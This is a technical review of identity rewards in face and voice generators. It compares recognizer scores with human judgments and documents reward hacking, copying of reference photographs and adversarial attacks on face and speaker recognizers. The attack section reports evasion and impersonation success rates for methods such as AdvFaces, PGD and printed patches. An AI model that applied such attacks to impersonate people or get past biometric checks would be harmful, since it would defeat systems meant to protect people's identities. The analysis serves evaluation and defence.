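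The penalty kept about two-thirds of the possible gain (0.116 out of 0.176) and prevented nearly all of the additional hacking. The version with a weaker penalty scored only 0.028 higher on identity than IPRO, but its hacking rate was 52%, compared with 10% for IPRO. Someone who looked only at the identity score would probably have preferred the weaker penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that, in language models, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. IPRO's results can't show whether this holds here, because they include no hacking rate for an unpenalized generator stopped when it reached 0.694.

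The other two generators also improved, from 0.477 to 0.696 and from 0.379 to 0.546. General measures of video quality hardly changed. The measure of movement fell by 1% to 7% for all three generators, which could be a mild form of the same stiffness.

The gain also appeared when Shen and colleagues rescored the videos with a second recognizer, CurricularFace. The average rose from 0.581 to 0.699, and this increase of 0.118 is as large as the one on ArcFace. There was no sign of the loss that REFace's face swaps showed under a held-out recognizer. But CurricularFace is closely related to ArcFace, and the comparison covers only the version with the penalty and the frame pool. A copied face would also score well on both recognizers.

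The other check was a user study with 96 volunteers and 50 input pictures. Volunteers saw a picture and two videos made from it, one from a generator trained with IPRO and one from the same generator without it. They chose the better video on each of four criteria or stated no preference. They preferred IPRO for preserving identity and rated the two about equally on visual quality, movement and following the text prompt. The movement result is reassuring, since stiff faces should have scored worse. However, the volunteers compared the videos with one small picture of a stranger, which is easier to match than the person's general appearance.

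### Keeping several people apart

UMO, the image generator by Cheng and colleagues, is a good argument for identity rewards because it addresses a fault that anyone can see. When asked for a picture of several people, generators often mix up their faces or give two of them nearly the same one. UMO's reward is meant to prevent this by matching each generated face to one reference.

Cheng and colleagues measured confusion by finding the two generated faces most similar to each reference and calculating

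1 − (second-highest similarity) / (highest similarity)

If the best match scores 0.60 and the next one 0.20, the result is 0.67. If both score 0.60, the result is zero, because the scores don't identify which face is meant to be the person. UMO further trains two existing generators, UNO and OmniGen2. The table shows the results for UNO on pictures with several subjects, with both measures out of 100.

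| Training | Identity score | Separation between people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 33.9 | 62.9 |
| Reward without matching | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Reward with matching (UMO) | 69.1 | 78.1 |

Fine-tuning on the same pictures accounts for only 2.1 of the 37.3 points gained, so nearly all the improvement comes from the reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary training barely improves identity because the face is a small part of the picture. Matching adds a few points to identity and much more to separation. With OmniGen2, the identity score rose from 40.8 to 71.6 and separation from 62.0 to 77.7.

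These measures are close to what the reward optimizes, so they can't show whether the pictures look more like the people. Cheng and colleagues also asked experts and non-experts to rank results from several methods, and UMO ranked above both original generators on identity, prompt following, aesthetics and overall performance. The results were less clear on another benchmark, where GPT-4.1 gave pictures an overall score for following the prompt and keeping the subjects consistent. UMO raised this score from 4.71 to 5.34 for UNO but left it almost unchanged for OmniGen2, at 7.16 compared with 7.18, even though OmniGen2's identity score doubled. This is weak evidence against a gain in likeness, since multimodal models are poor at telling individuals apart.

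### Copying the reference photograph

These generators typically fail by copying the reference photograph's pose, expression and lighting, even when the user asked for something else. As with face swaps, the usual comparison with that same photograph can't detect the copying.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, present a test that separates copying from a more general resemblance. Their MultiID-Bench has 435 cases. Each has a real photograph of one to four people, a written description of it, and a different photograph of each person. The generator receives the description and the different photographs, which serve as references, but not the described photograph, called the target. The benchmark then measures how similar each generated face is to the reference and to the target. Let θ_gt be the angle between the embeddings of the generated face and the target, θ_gr the angle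 between the generated face and the reference, and θ_tr the angle between the target and the reference. The copy-paste score is

M = (θ_gt − θ_gr) / θ_tr

A score of 1 means the output matches the reference, and −1 means it matches the target. Another real photograph of the person should be about equally close to both, so it should score around zero.

In the cases with one person, the reference and the target have an average similarity of 0.521, an angle of about 59 degrees. UMO's outputs have an average similarity of 0.732 to the reference, or 43 degrees, and 0.458 to the target, or 63 degrees. The formula gives 20/59, or 0.34, for these averages, which is close to the published average of 0.359.

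| Generator | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |

UMO's outputs are much closer to the reference than another real photograph of the person usually is, but further from the target. The usual identity score counts all that extra closeness to the reference as success.

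The two similarities also help show what UMO improved. If training improved only what the person's photographs have in common, both similarities should rise by the same amount. If it only moved outputs towards the reference's embedding, similarity to the target would still rise, because the two photographs are alike, but only 0.521 times as much. UMO improves on UNO by 0.304 in similarity to the reference and 0.154 in similarity to the target, a ratio of 0.51. For its gains over OmniGen2, the ratio is 0.36. Neither ratio is higher than copying alone would produce, so the result holds whichever of the two versions of UMO the benchmark scored. For pictures of two people, the ratios are 0.48 and 0.33.

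This calculation uses averages, so individual pictures may differ. The gain in likeness may still be real, because the reference is a real picture of the person and a face that moves closer to it will usually look more like them. But there is no evidence in the figures that UMO learned to show the person better in other poses and expressions, which is the purpose of identity-preserving generation.

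A generator can be trained with a recognizer and copy much less. WithAnyone, Xu and colleagues' own generator, also trains with an ArcFace loss, but half of the examples in one stage of training use one photograph of the person as input and a different one as the desired result. Reproducing the input then no longer gives the best score. WithAnyone matches UMO's similarity to the target, while its similarity to the reference is 0.154 lower. In an experiment on pictures of two people, leaving out that stage raised similarity to the reference from 0.551 to 0.625 but similarity to the target only from 0.405 to 0.406, so the 0.074 increase in similarity to the reference seems to be entirely copying.

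Copying does not require a recognizer loss. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) built a generator for group pictures one component at a time and tested each version on the MultiID-Bench cases with three or four people.

| Version | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct pictures | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| With other photographs as references, and degraded inputs | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
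| With an ArcFace loss as well | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

The first version copied the most, although it had no ArcFace loss. It was trained to reconstruct pictures from faces cut out of those same pictures, so pasting the face back was the easiest solution. Replacing some of those faces with other photographs of the same people largely stopped the copying but also removed most of the resemblance. Adding the ArcFace loss then restored much of the resemblance, raising similarity to the reference by 0.309 and to the target by 0.209. The gain for the target is 0.68 times the gain for the reference, which is more than copying alone would produce if photographs of the same person are about as similar here as in the single-person cases. The generator also receives an ArcFace embedding as input, so a score from a similar recognizer is not independent evidence.

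People can see the copying too. Xu and colleagues had ten participants rank 230 groups of pictures, and the rankings for copying had a moderate positive correlation with the copy-paste score. The participants also ranked WithAnyone best on average for identity.

The problem affects comparisons between models too. Across generators that make videos of a given subject, *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between how much a model gained from copying and how well it did on conventional measures. The correlation was the same when the researchers measured copying from pixels instead of embeddings. Ranking generators by these measures may therefore partly rank them by how much they copy.

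### What listeners heard in DMOSpeech

In *DMOSpeech*, Li, Kumar and Jin (2024) started with a speech generator that needed 128 denoising steps and trained a faster version that needed four. With so few steps, they could pass gradients from a speaker recognizer through the whole generator. They also used a loss from a speech recognition model to make the words correct.

They tested the losses separately and together, and asked native English speakers to rate the results from 1 to 5. To remove careless raters, they included hidden samples with known answers, such as recordings of the wrong speaker, which should score below 3.

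| Version | Speaker score | Rated voice similarity | Rated naturalness | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.67 | 3.51 | 4.37 | 2.19% |
| Original 128-step generator | 0.55 | 4.03 | 4.22 | 9.51% |
| Four steps, neither loss | 0.53 | 3.69 | 4.19 | 5.67% |
| Speaker loss only | 0.70 | 4.35 | 4.07 | 6.62% |
| Word loss only | 0.55 | 3.73 | 4.25 | 1.79% |
| Both losses (DMOSpeech) | 0.69 | 4.35 | 4.27 | 1.94% |

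The speaker loss raised rated voice similarity from 3.69 to 4.35. This is strong evidence of an audible gain, because people judged the similarity and the two versions differed only in that loss. But on its own, the loss also made the speech less natural and increased word errors. Adding the word loss removed both side effects without lowering the similarity rating.

The ratings for real recordings show that speech can sound more similar to a recording without being closer to the speaker's identity. Listeners compared each sample with the prompt, the short recording given to the generator. They rated other real recordings of the same speaker 3.51 and DMOSpeech's samples 4.35. Since a generator can't sound more like a speaker than the speaker does, the ratings must also reflect qualities that vary between recordings, such as mood, speaking style and perhaps background sound. DMOSpeech seems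 to reproduce more of these qualities than a second real recording does, much as UMO's faces are closer to the reference than another photograph would be.

The recognizer also barely detected a change that listeners noticed. Cutting the generator from 128 steps to four, with neither loss, lowered the recognizer's speaker score by only 0.02 but lowered listeners' similarity rating by 0.34. Li, Kumar and Jin think the faster generator kept the speaker's broad features but lost some of what made the voice distinctive.

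Across individual samples, the correlation between the speaker score and rated voice similarity was 0.55, so the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation is noise in individual ratings, which would make the score look worse than it is. However, the correlation covers all of the listening tests, which included both good and poor generators. A score that easily separates good generators from poor ones may be much less useful for choosing between two good samples from one generator, which is what a reward has to do.

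The speaker scores are not held-out results. Li, Kumar and Jin trained the recognizer in their loss to imitate two existing recognizers, one of which appears to have calculated the scores in the table. The listening tests are therefore much better evidence than the rise in speaker score from 0.53 to 0.70.

### Limiting what a voice reward counts

A continuous speaker score probably responds to more than the speaker's identity. When Li, Kumar and Jin added the speaker loss, the correlation between the generated speech and the prompt rose from 0.36 to 0.54 for variation in pitch, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for variation in loudness. This helps users who want to keep the prompt's mood, but is a problem for those who want the same voice in a different mood.

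*FlexiVoice* tackles the second case. Its users can provide a recording of a voice and a written instruction such as "happy". In one stage of training, its developers deliberately created conflicts, for example by pairing a happy instruction with a sad recording. That stage uses GRPO, and candidate i receives the advantage

A_i = (e_i − mean(e)) / std(e) + (v_i − mean(v)) / std(v)

where e_i is the probability that an emotion classifier gives to the requested emotion. The value v_i is 1 if a speaker recognizer called CAM++ accepts the candidate as the same speaker, and 0 if it doesn't. With a continuous similarity score in place of v_i, a candidate that became happier could lose similarity to the sad recording, so the second term would punish what the first rewards. This may be why FlexiVoice did better with the yes-or-no reward.

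The yes-or-no reward also changes how long the recognizer influences training. If seven of eight candidates pass, each of the seven gets 0.38 from the second term and the eighth gets −2.65. If all eight pass, the term is zero for every candidate, so only emotion matters and training no longer pushes the speaker score higher. However, a candidate the recognizer wrongly accepts gets the same credit as a real match.

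The AuK speech model counts speaker similarity only if the words are correct, so a higher similarity score can't make up for wrong words. If a reward simply added the speaker score to the share of correct words, a candidate with a speaker score of 0.70 and every word right would get 1.70, but one with a score of 0.80 and 95% of the words right would get 1.75 and rank higher. Under AuK's rule, the second candidate would get no credit for similarity. DMOSpeech shows that the risk is real, because its speaker loss caused extra word errors when used on its own. Its developers added a second loss, which reduces the errors but still allows a trade between correct words and similarity.

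### Gradients compared with samples

DMOSpeech, IPRO and UMO pass the recognizer's gradient into the generator, while FlexiVoice only scores finished samples. Shen and colleagues compared several training methods on the same video generator.

| Training method | ArcFace score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | – |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.628 | 0.050 |
| Scored samples (GRPO) | 0.633 | 0.055 |
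| Ordinary fine-tuning with a face loss | 0.639 | 0.061 |
| Gradient from ArcFace (IPRO) | 0.694 | 0.116 |
| Gradient from CLIP instead of ArcFace | 0.610 | 0.032 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. DPO and GRPO each gained less than half as much as IPRO. GRPO had little variation between videos to learn from, and Shen and colleagues think DPO gained less because its pairs also differed in ways unrelated to identity, such as sharpness.

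A larger gain does not necessarily mean a closer likeness, because ArcFace supplied both IPRO's reward and the scores in this table. The study also reports no hacking rates for DPO or GRPO. A fair comparison would involve training the generator with each method to the same identity score, then asking people which videos looked more like the person.

Training with gradients may find false gains faster than training with sampling, because a gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score, including changes too small to see. With sampling, training can only favour outputs that the generator already produces by chance, and patterns that exploit the recognizer may be rare among them. The CLIP result shows that a gradient can also bring gains on a recognizer not used in training, although this gain was only about a quarter of IPRO's. False gains also occur without gradients. In Ho and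 colleagues' inversion experiments, about a quarter of the counted successes were false even when the optimizer received only the classifier's predicted label.

The developers who used gradients applied them mainly near the end of generation. Shen and colleagues got 70% of IPRO's gain by passing the gradient through only the last denoising step, and going from four steps to five added only 0.002. When they used earlier, noisier steps instead, the score was 0.646. Cheng and colleagues chose one step at random from the last ten of UNO's 25, where identity scores were already stable.

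Late steps mostly settle fine detail, since the overall composition is already in place. The gain could be real likeness, because small details of the eyes or mouth can decide whether a face looks like the right person. It could also come from faint patterns that only recognizers respond to, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

### No tests for invisible features

None of the reports on IPRO, UMO and DMOSpeech describes a test for adversarial features that people cannot see or hear. Gemini looked for stiff faces and visible artifacts, so it would not have counted a subtle pattern that raised the ArcFace score as hacking. The MultiID-Bench measures also depend on face embeddings, so a pattern that recognizers associate with a person could raise the similarity to both photographs without any visible change.

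CurricularFace, the second recognizer used for IPRO, comes closest to such a test. It makes it unlikely that the gain comes from features specific to ArcFace, but it may respond to many of the same invisible patterns. In the face swapper ALADDIN, even a held-out recognizer gave higher scores to a version with visible damage.

Human judgments are more useful, but the studies used them to compare whole systems, not to explain the rise in the score. DMOSpeech's listeners heard a clear difference when the speaker loss was added, so the loss did more than exploit the recognizer. Inaudible patterns may still have contributed to the higher speaker score. Similarly, the volunteers' preference in the IPRO study shows that some of the 0.116 gain was visible, but the study doesn't measure how much.

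## What people see and hear

A recognizer's identity score can stand in for likeness only where it matches human judgments. Several recent studies collected both for the same faces or voices. The two differ most strikingly for InSwapper, one of the face swappers in the ALADDIN comparison.

### A swap that outscored a real photograph

*MYSTIQUE* presents a face swapper that researchers at Netflix and two universities built for film and television. The swapper takes the pose, expression, lighting and hair from one picture, the driving image, and the identity from photographs of another person, the target. They compared it with twelve other swappers and two commercial image generators on 240 pairs of people. For each target, they supplied 24 photographs and held back 24 others for scoring. A system's identity score is the average cosine similarity between its result and the held-back photographs.

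| | ArcFace | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.706 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| Real photo of the target | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Photo of another person | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

InSwapper scored higher than MYSTIQUE on all three recognizers, and higher than a real photograph on two of them. MYSTIQUE should have had an advantage on AdaFace, because its developers used that recognizer for an identity loss in the first stage of training. Rescoring with a second or third recognizer would therefore have confirmed InSwapper's lead.

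In each trial, one of 42 raters saw three photographs of the target, the driving image, and two unlabeled results, one of them from MYSTIQUE. The rater chose which result looked more like the target and which looked more realistic, and could not declare a tie. In 210 trials against InSwapper, raters chose MYSTIQUE's result as the better likeness 97.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 99.5%).

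### What it means to beat a real photo

The score of a typical real photograph is a useful upper limit, because a face swap can't look more like a person than the person does. Any score above that must come from something other than a closer likeness.

That something need not be an adversarial feature. MYSTIQUE's developers gave InSwapper the average embedding of the target's 24 photographs, which evens out differences in pose, lighting and age. If two photographs of a person have a typical cosine of ρ, the average of n embeddings has a cosine with one further photograph of about

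ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With ρ = 0.677 and n = 24, this comes to 0.81. A picture that reproduced the average embedding perfectly would score higher than any ordinary photograph of the person because it would be more typical. InSwapper's results fit this account. It scored 0.606 on ArcFace with one photograph and exceeded the real photograph's score only with five or more.

A rise above the real photograph's score is therefore not evidence of likeness, and false gains could begin at a much lower score. InSwapper scored slightly higher with just one photograph than MYSTIQUE did with 24.

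InSwapper also has an advantage with this particular judge, an ArcFace model. The recognizer that supplies InSwapper's description of the target's face was trained on different data, but the two models' similarity scores across 141 photographs had a correlation of 0.98.

### Why raters may have rejected InSwapper

The most serious alternative explanation is picture quality. InSwapper generates faces only 128 pixels wide, compared with 256 for MYSTIQUE. Raters also found MYSTIQUE's results more realistic in 97.6% of the trials comparing the two, so they may have rejected InSwapper's faces because they were blurred rather than because they were poor likenesses. The table shows how often raters preferred some of the other systems to MYSTIQUE.

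| System | Resolution (pixels) | ArcFace score | Chosen over MYSTIQUE for likeness | Chosen over MYSTIQUE for realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 128 | 0.715 | 2% | 2% |
| GHOST | 256 | 0.548 | 1% | 0% |
| HifiFace | 256 | 0.528 | 0% | 0% |
| FaceDancer | 256 | 0.394 | 19% | 38% |
| Face-Adapter | 512 | 0.501 | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-Image | 1,024 | 0.414 | 63% | 85% |

Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because GHOST and HifiFace work at the same resolution as MYSTIQUE and did no better than InSwapper. Realism is harder to rule out, because ranking all fourteen rivals by how often raters chose them for likeness gives almost the same order as ranking them by realism, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The rank correlation between likeness and the ArcFace score is −0.34, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only fourteen systems.

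When raters found a rival's result more realistic, they still chose MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness 43% of the time, so they weren't simply giving the same answer to both questions. But they found InSwapper's result more realistic in only about five trials, too few to show what they would have said about an equally sharp InSwapper face.

The GPT-Image result makes it harder to assume that the raters were simply right. They preferred GPT-Image to MYSTIQUE for likeness, although its ArcFace score was far lower, at 0.414 against 0.601. Either the ArcFace scores misrank likeness in this comparison too, or realism swayed the raters, in which case it could also have swayed them against InSwapper.

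Lighting is a less likely explanation. InSwapper follows the lighting of the driving image more closely than MYSTIQUE, which makes the skin lighter in 88% of pairs. Across the eight main rivals, raters chose MYSTIQUE for likeness 88.8% to 90.8% of the time, whether the target and the person in the driving image were closely matched or differed in sex, in ethnicity and skin brightness, or in age.

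### The outline of the face

InSwapper also tends to keep the jawline of the person in the driving image, which is a real failure of likeness. MYSTIQUE's developers measured this using 29 computer-generated characters in 348 pairs. They could render the target with the pose, expression and lighting of the driving image, so they knew exactly what a perfect swap would look like. They scored how closely each result's jawline followed the driving image, from 0 for not at all to 1 for a copy. InSwapper scored 0.81 and MYSTIQUE 0.34.

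They also measured the distance from each result's jawline to the correct one, in units of half the distance between the eyes. The distance was 0.128 for the unchanged driving image, 0.116 for InSwapper and 0.083 for MYSTIQUE. InSwapper therefore removed only about a tenth of the error.

The ArcFace score barely changes with this error. The clearest evidence comes from comparing MYSTIQUE before and after training designed to stop it from copying the driving face. The jawline distance fell from 0.124 to 0.081, a large improvement, but the ArcFace score rose only from 0.599 to 0.616. Without that training, using 24 photographs instead of one raised the ArcFace score from 0.470 to 0.599 but left the jawline distance almost unchanged. Other parts of the face may have improved, but nobody could tell from the score alone that the jawline had not.

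Small facial features can also go missing. For three people, the developers looked for a mole on the cheek, a gap between the front teeth and dimples. InSwapper never reproduced the mole or the gap, no matter how many photographs it was given, even though its ArcFace scores were higher than MYSTIQUE's in all three examples.

Still, the outline alone doesn't explain the raters' choices. Of the eight main rivals, InSwapper had the most accurate jawlines. Face-Adapter's were less accurate than those in an unchanged driving image, yet raters chose Face-Adapter over MYSTIQUE far more often than they chose InSwapper over MYSTIQUE.

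### A study by the system's own developers

MYSTIQUE's developers ran the user study themselves and chose the settings for the rival systems. They also corrected their own system's masks by hand for 21 of the 240 pairs, which changed its ArcFace score by at most 0.004. They took sensible precautions, such as showing MYSTIQUE's result on the left in half of the comparisons.

Agreement between raters was modest. When two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice about likeness 82.0% of the time, but they would have agreed 72.6% of the time by chance because most choices favored MYSTIQUE. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.820 − 0.726)/(1 − 0.726), or 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

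Bias of this sort could turn an even contest into a 60% preference, but probably not a 98% one. InSwapper's higher scores on three recognizers almost certainly did not reflect greater visible likeness. It is unclear how much its faces fell short because they were blurry and how much because they looked like somebody else. The study also can't show how much of an identity reward's gain is false, because it includes no version of InSwapper made without a recognizer.

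### What makes two faces look alike

A fairer test of a recognizer would show people faces of equal quality. In *PerFace*, Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) came close by using only face swaps. They put three people's faces onto the same target picture with the same swapper, so all three results had the same hair and similar flaws. Participants then chose which of two results looked more like the third.

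When all three raters agreed on a comparison, ArcFace made the same choice 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six other face models scored between 57.6% and 75.0%. When Kumagai and colleagues trained ArcFace further on human choices, its agreement rose to 91.7%. In a separate test on faces not used in that training, it rose from 69.0% to 86.2%. ArcFace can evidently learn much of what people respond to, but its ordinary training does little to encourage this.

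In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied a case closer to what a generator does, where all the pictures compared start from the same person. They edited photographs of 120 people to make pairs of altered versions, changing between 3 and 15 of 20 features, such as nose size or the distance between the pupils. Seventy-eight participants chose which version looked more like the original. Face proportions and forehead height influenced their choices much more than mouth size or lip color. A face swap that keeps the wrong outline is likely to get those proportions wrong.

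Huang and colleagues then trained a similarity measure on these choices. It matched people's choices on 87.0% of the comparisons set aside for testing, significantly more often than ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet did. The test was somewhat uneven because the new measure had been trained on the same kind of edits, the test set held fewer than 100 sets of faces, and Huang and colleagues had removed comparisons on which people were divided. When they trained the measure on one collection of photographs and tested it on another, agreement was 81.3%.

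A recognizer isn't always wrong when its scores differ from people's judgments. A good recognizer should ignore a change in lip color or hair length, but people asked which picture looks more similar may not.

### Better verifiers, no better agreement with listeners

In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the speaker recognizer that makes the fewest mistakes is also the best guide to what listeners hear, as developers often assume. They trained recognizers in 35 ways, combining five network set-ups with seven training objectives. They measured accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false accepts and false rejections are equal.

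The test used 16,905 pairs of recordings by different speakers, which listeners had rated from 1 to 6 for how similar the voices sounded. Each recognizer's agreement with listeners was the rank correlation between its cosine scores and those ratings. Across the 35 recognizers, this agreement had a correlation of 0.07 with the equal error rate, so a recognizer's accuracy was practically unrelated to its agreement with listeners.

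The training objective mattered much more. With one popular network, ECAPA-TDNN, agreement was only 0.11 after training with ArcFace's margin loss, but 0.41 after training with an objective that compares each recording with the speaker's other recordings. Both recognizers had the same equal error rate, 1.47%.

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to how many directions a recognizer uses to spread speakers out. They measure this by the effective dimensionality

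d_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is how much the speakers' average embeddings vary along direction i. Four directions with equal variation give d_eff = 4. If the variation is 7 in one direction and 1 in each of the other three, d_eff is 100/52, or about 1.9. The correlation between d_eff and agreement with listeners was −0.95, so recognizers that used fewer directions agreed with people more.

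They then limited the network to 3 numbers per voice instead of 192. For the objective with the worst agreement, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but the equal error rate also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%. Perhaps listeners compare strangers' voices by a few broad qualities, such as how high or rough they are, while an accurate recognizer also uses many finer distinctions. A reward based on the 3-number version would be a poor remedy because it would accept many strangers who merely sound similar.

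If this is right, a generator can raise an accurate recognizer's score by changing many features of a voice that listeners give little weight to. Those features may still contain real information about the speaker, which a friend or relative might notice.

### What a speaker embedding contains

Recognizers also miss things that listeners can hear. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict measurable properties of speech from the embeddings of seven recognizers. They predicted average pitch and several measures of voice quality well, but not speaking rate, the length of sounds, or how much pitch and loudness varied. A cloned voice with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm could therefore score well.

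The embeddings also contained information unrelated to the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues divided one person's recordings into two groups and tested whether a recognizer could tell the groups apart. Because the speaker was the same, the equal error rate should have been 50%, and it was when the groups were random. When one group held the shorter recordings and the other the longer ones, the rate fell to between 30% and 39%.

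Recording conditions had larger effects. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered the rate to between 15% and 38%, depending on the recognizer. Filters that changed the balance of high and low frequencies, but not who the speaker seemed to be, lowered it to 7% or less for the recognizer GE2E. Matching the frequency balance of the two groups brought the rate back to about 50% for most recognizers.

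A generator trained on a speaker reward could therefore score higher by imitating the microphone, the background noise or even the length of the reference recording. Listeners might notice some of this and count it as similarity, as DMOSpeech's listeners may have done.

### Judging strangers

In nearly all of these studies, people judged faces or voices they did not know. Listeners are not very good at judging unfamiliar voices. Chen and colleagues cite human error rates of 17.7% on the collection they used for their listener ratings and 15.8% to 26.5% on another. On that second collection, most of their own recognizers had equal error rates between 1% and 3%. Carbonneau and colleagues add that people who don't know a speaker have trouble judging habits such as rhythm and pronunciation. Even if strangers notice no difference between a clone and the real voice, the speaker's family may hear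 one at once.

Unfamiliar faces raise a similar problem, because researchers still disagree about how well people recognize them from a new angle. About two-fifths of the targets in *MYSTIQUE*'s user study were celebrities. Raters preferred MYSTIQUE over the eight main rivals almost as often for celebrities (89.3%) as for other targets (90.3%). That is mildly reassuring, although raters may not have known many of the celebrities.

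Huang and colleagues found that White and Asian participants paid more attention to facial proportions in faces from their own group, and more to skin color and cheek shape in faces from outside it. A panel of raters drawn mostly from one group could therefore approve likenesses that another panel would reject.

### Ordinary samples and optimized ones

A high average correlation between a recognizer and people can also be misleading. In the voice ratings, a measure that outputs 1 for two recordings of the same speaker and 0 for any other pair would reach a rank correlation of 0.715 with listeners over all the pairs, but it would not show which of two imperfect clones is closer. Chen and colleagues left out same-speaker pairs for this reason.

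Optimized samples make the problem worse. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the judgments of 864 people. The networks shared a basic design but were trained on different tasks, such as identifying people, sorting objects, reconstructing pictures, or inferring the shape, skin, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face. Participants arranged six pairs of faces at a time by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Guo and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each network's ordering and each participant's.

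No two networks differed significantly in how well they matched people's judgments of randomly chosen, computer-generated faces seen from the front. Clear differences appeared when Guo and colleagues optimized pairs of faces to make the networks disagree. For faces seen from varying angles, the gap between two of the networks grew from 0.07 with random faces to 0.31 with optimized ones, on a scale close to the correlation itself. All six networks predicted people's judgments less well than other participants' judgments did, and for frontal faces the optimized pairs made this shortfall larger.

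Some of the results are encouraging for recognizers. The network trained to identify people in real photographs best matched human judgments of photorealistic faces. Across all conditions, it tied for first with the object classifier and the network that inferred shape and lighting. Networks that did better on random faces mostly did better on optimized ones too. However, Guo and colleagues used whichever layer of each network best matched human judgments, while an identity reward normally uses only the final embedding.

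Their faces were also optimized to make several networks disagree, whereas training with an identity reward optimizes faces for one network to accept. Reward training could therefore reduce that network's agreement with people by more or less than their method did. A direct test would show people a generator's output from before and after reward training at the same resolution, mixed with real photographs of the person and of somebody similar. Ideally, some of the raters would know the person.

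## What attacks on biometric systems show

Security researchers deliberately raise a recognizer's score without adding likeness, which training on an identity reward may do by accident. In many of their experiments, the altered picture must still look like someone other than the target, so every match is false. They also report how often a system accepts the result at a known false accept rate, so readers can easily compare an attack's success rate with chance.

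### Avoiding recognition and reaching a chosen person

Someone who attacks a face recognizer may want to avoid being recognized or to impersonate a particular person. Optimizing an identity reward resembles impersonation because the goal is to match one given identity.

Impersonating a chosen person is usually much harder than avoiding recognition. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a recognizer tells a given person apart from about 999 in every 1,000 strangers. An attacker can avoid recognition by making a picture score like any of those 999, but passing as one chosen stranger requires reaching the small region of embedding space around that stranger.

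*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025) traces wearable attacks to patterned eyeglass frames that researchers printed in 2016. Wearers nearly always escaped recognition, but attempts to pass as a chosen person worked well for some pairs of wearer and target and mostly failed for others.

Deb and colleagues tested both aims in 2019 with AdvFaces, a network that makes small changes to a photograph. They trained it against FaceNet and tried the altered photographs on recognizers not used in training. For comparison, they ran a standard attack called PGD, which follows a recognizer's gradient and can change every pixel. The table shows how often each attack succeeded at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

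| Recognizer | Avoidance, AdvFaces | Avoidance, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.67% | 99.70% | 20.85% | 76.79% |
| SphereFace | 97.22% | 99.34% | 20.19% | 9.03% |
| ArcFace | 64.53% | 33.25% | 24.30% | 19.50% |
| Commercial system | 82.98% | 18.74% | 20.75% | 1.76% |

The paper's headline success rates for AdvFaces are 97.22% for avoidance and 24.30% for impersonation. These figures seem to cover only recognizers that the attacker did not know, because the rate for FaceNet, the recognizer used in training, is higher at 99.67%. Even the 24.30% rate is about 240 times the rate at which strangers match by chance.

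Later avoidance attacks also transfer easily to other recognizers. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes changes made against ArcFace that lowered the average similarity on three other recognizers by about 0.98, leaving at most about 0.02, which is no more than two strangers would typically score. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a physical patch designed against ArcFace worked better on FaceNet. Indoors, ArcFace misidentified the ten subjects in 63.4% of video frames, and FaceNet did so in 92.0%.

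Impersonation with a patch is less reliable. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports success rates of 54% against a ResNet50 recognizer and 27% against FaceNet. On FaceNet, the patch raised average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the attacker's own face was still 69%. On ResNet50, the attack succeeded twice as often even though similarity to the target rose only from 66% to 77%. ResNet50 already gave random pairs of people a similarity of 68%, so there was much less distance between identities.

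The same division exists for voices. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) treats impersonation as the more challenging kind of attack on speaker recognizers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack, made with full knowledge of the recognizer, that succeeded 98% of the time with digital files but only 50% when played aloud. Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones evidently spoil some adversarial features. A generator in reward training passes its samples to the recognizer digitally, so playback doesn't degrade them.

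### When false matches transfer

Rescoring the impersonation pictures with a held-out recognizer would have exposed most of PGD's effect as specific to FaceNet. PGD succeeded 76.79% of the time on FaceNet and at most 19.50% on the other recognizers shown. AdvFaces started from a much lower rate, but that rate barely fell on the other recognizers and even rose a little on ArcFace, so rescoring would have suggested that its gain was real.

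Yet the AdvFaces pictures hardly differed from the attacker's own photographs, with an average structural similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. This is the clearest evidence I know of that a false gain in measured likeness can carry over more or less intact to a different recognizer. It confirms for faces what Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on small photographs of objects only suggested.

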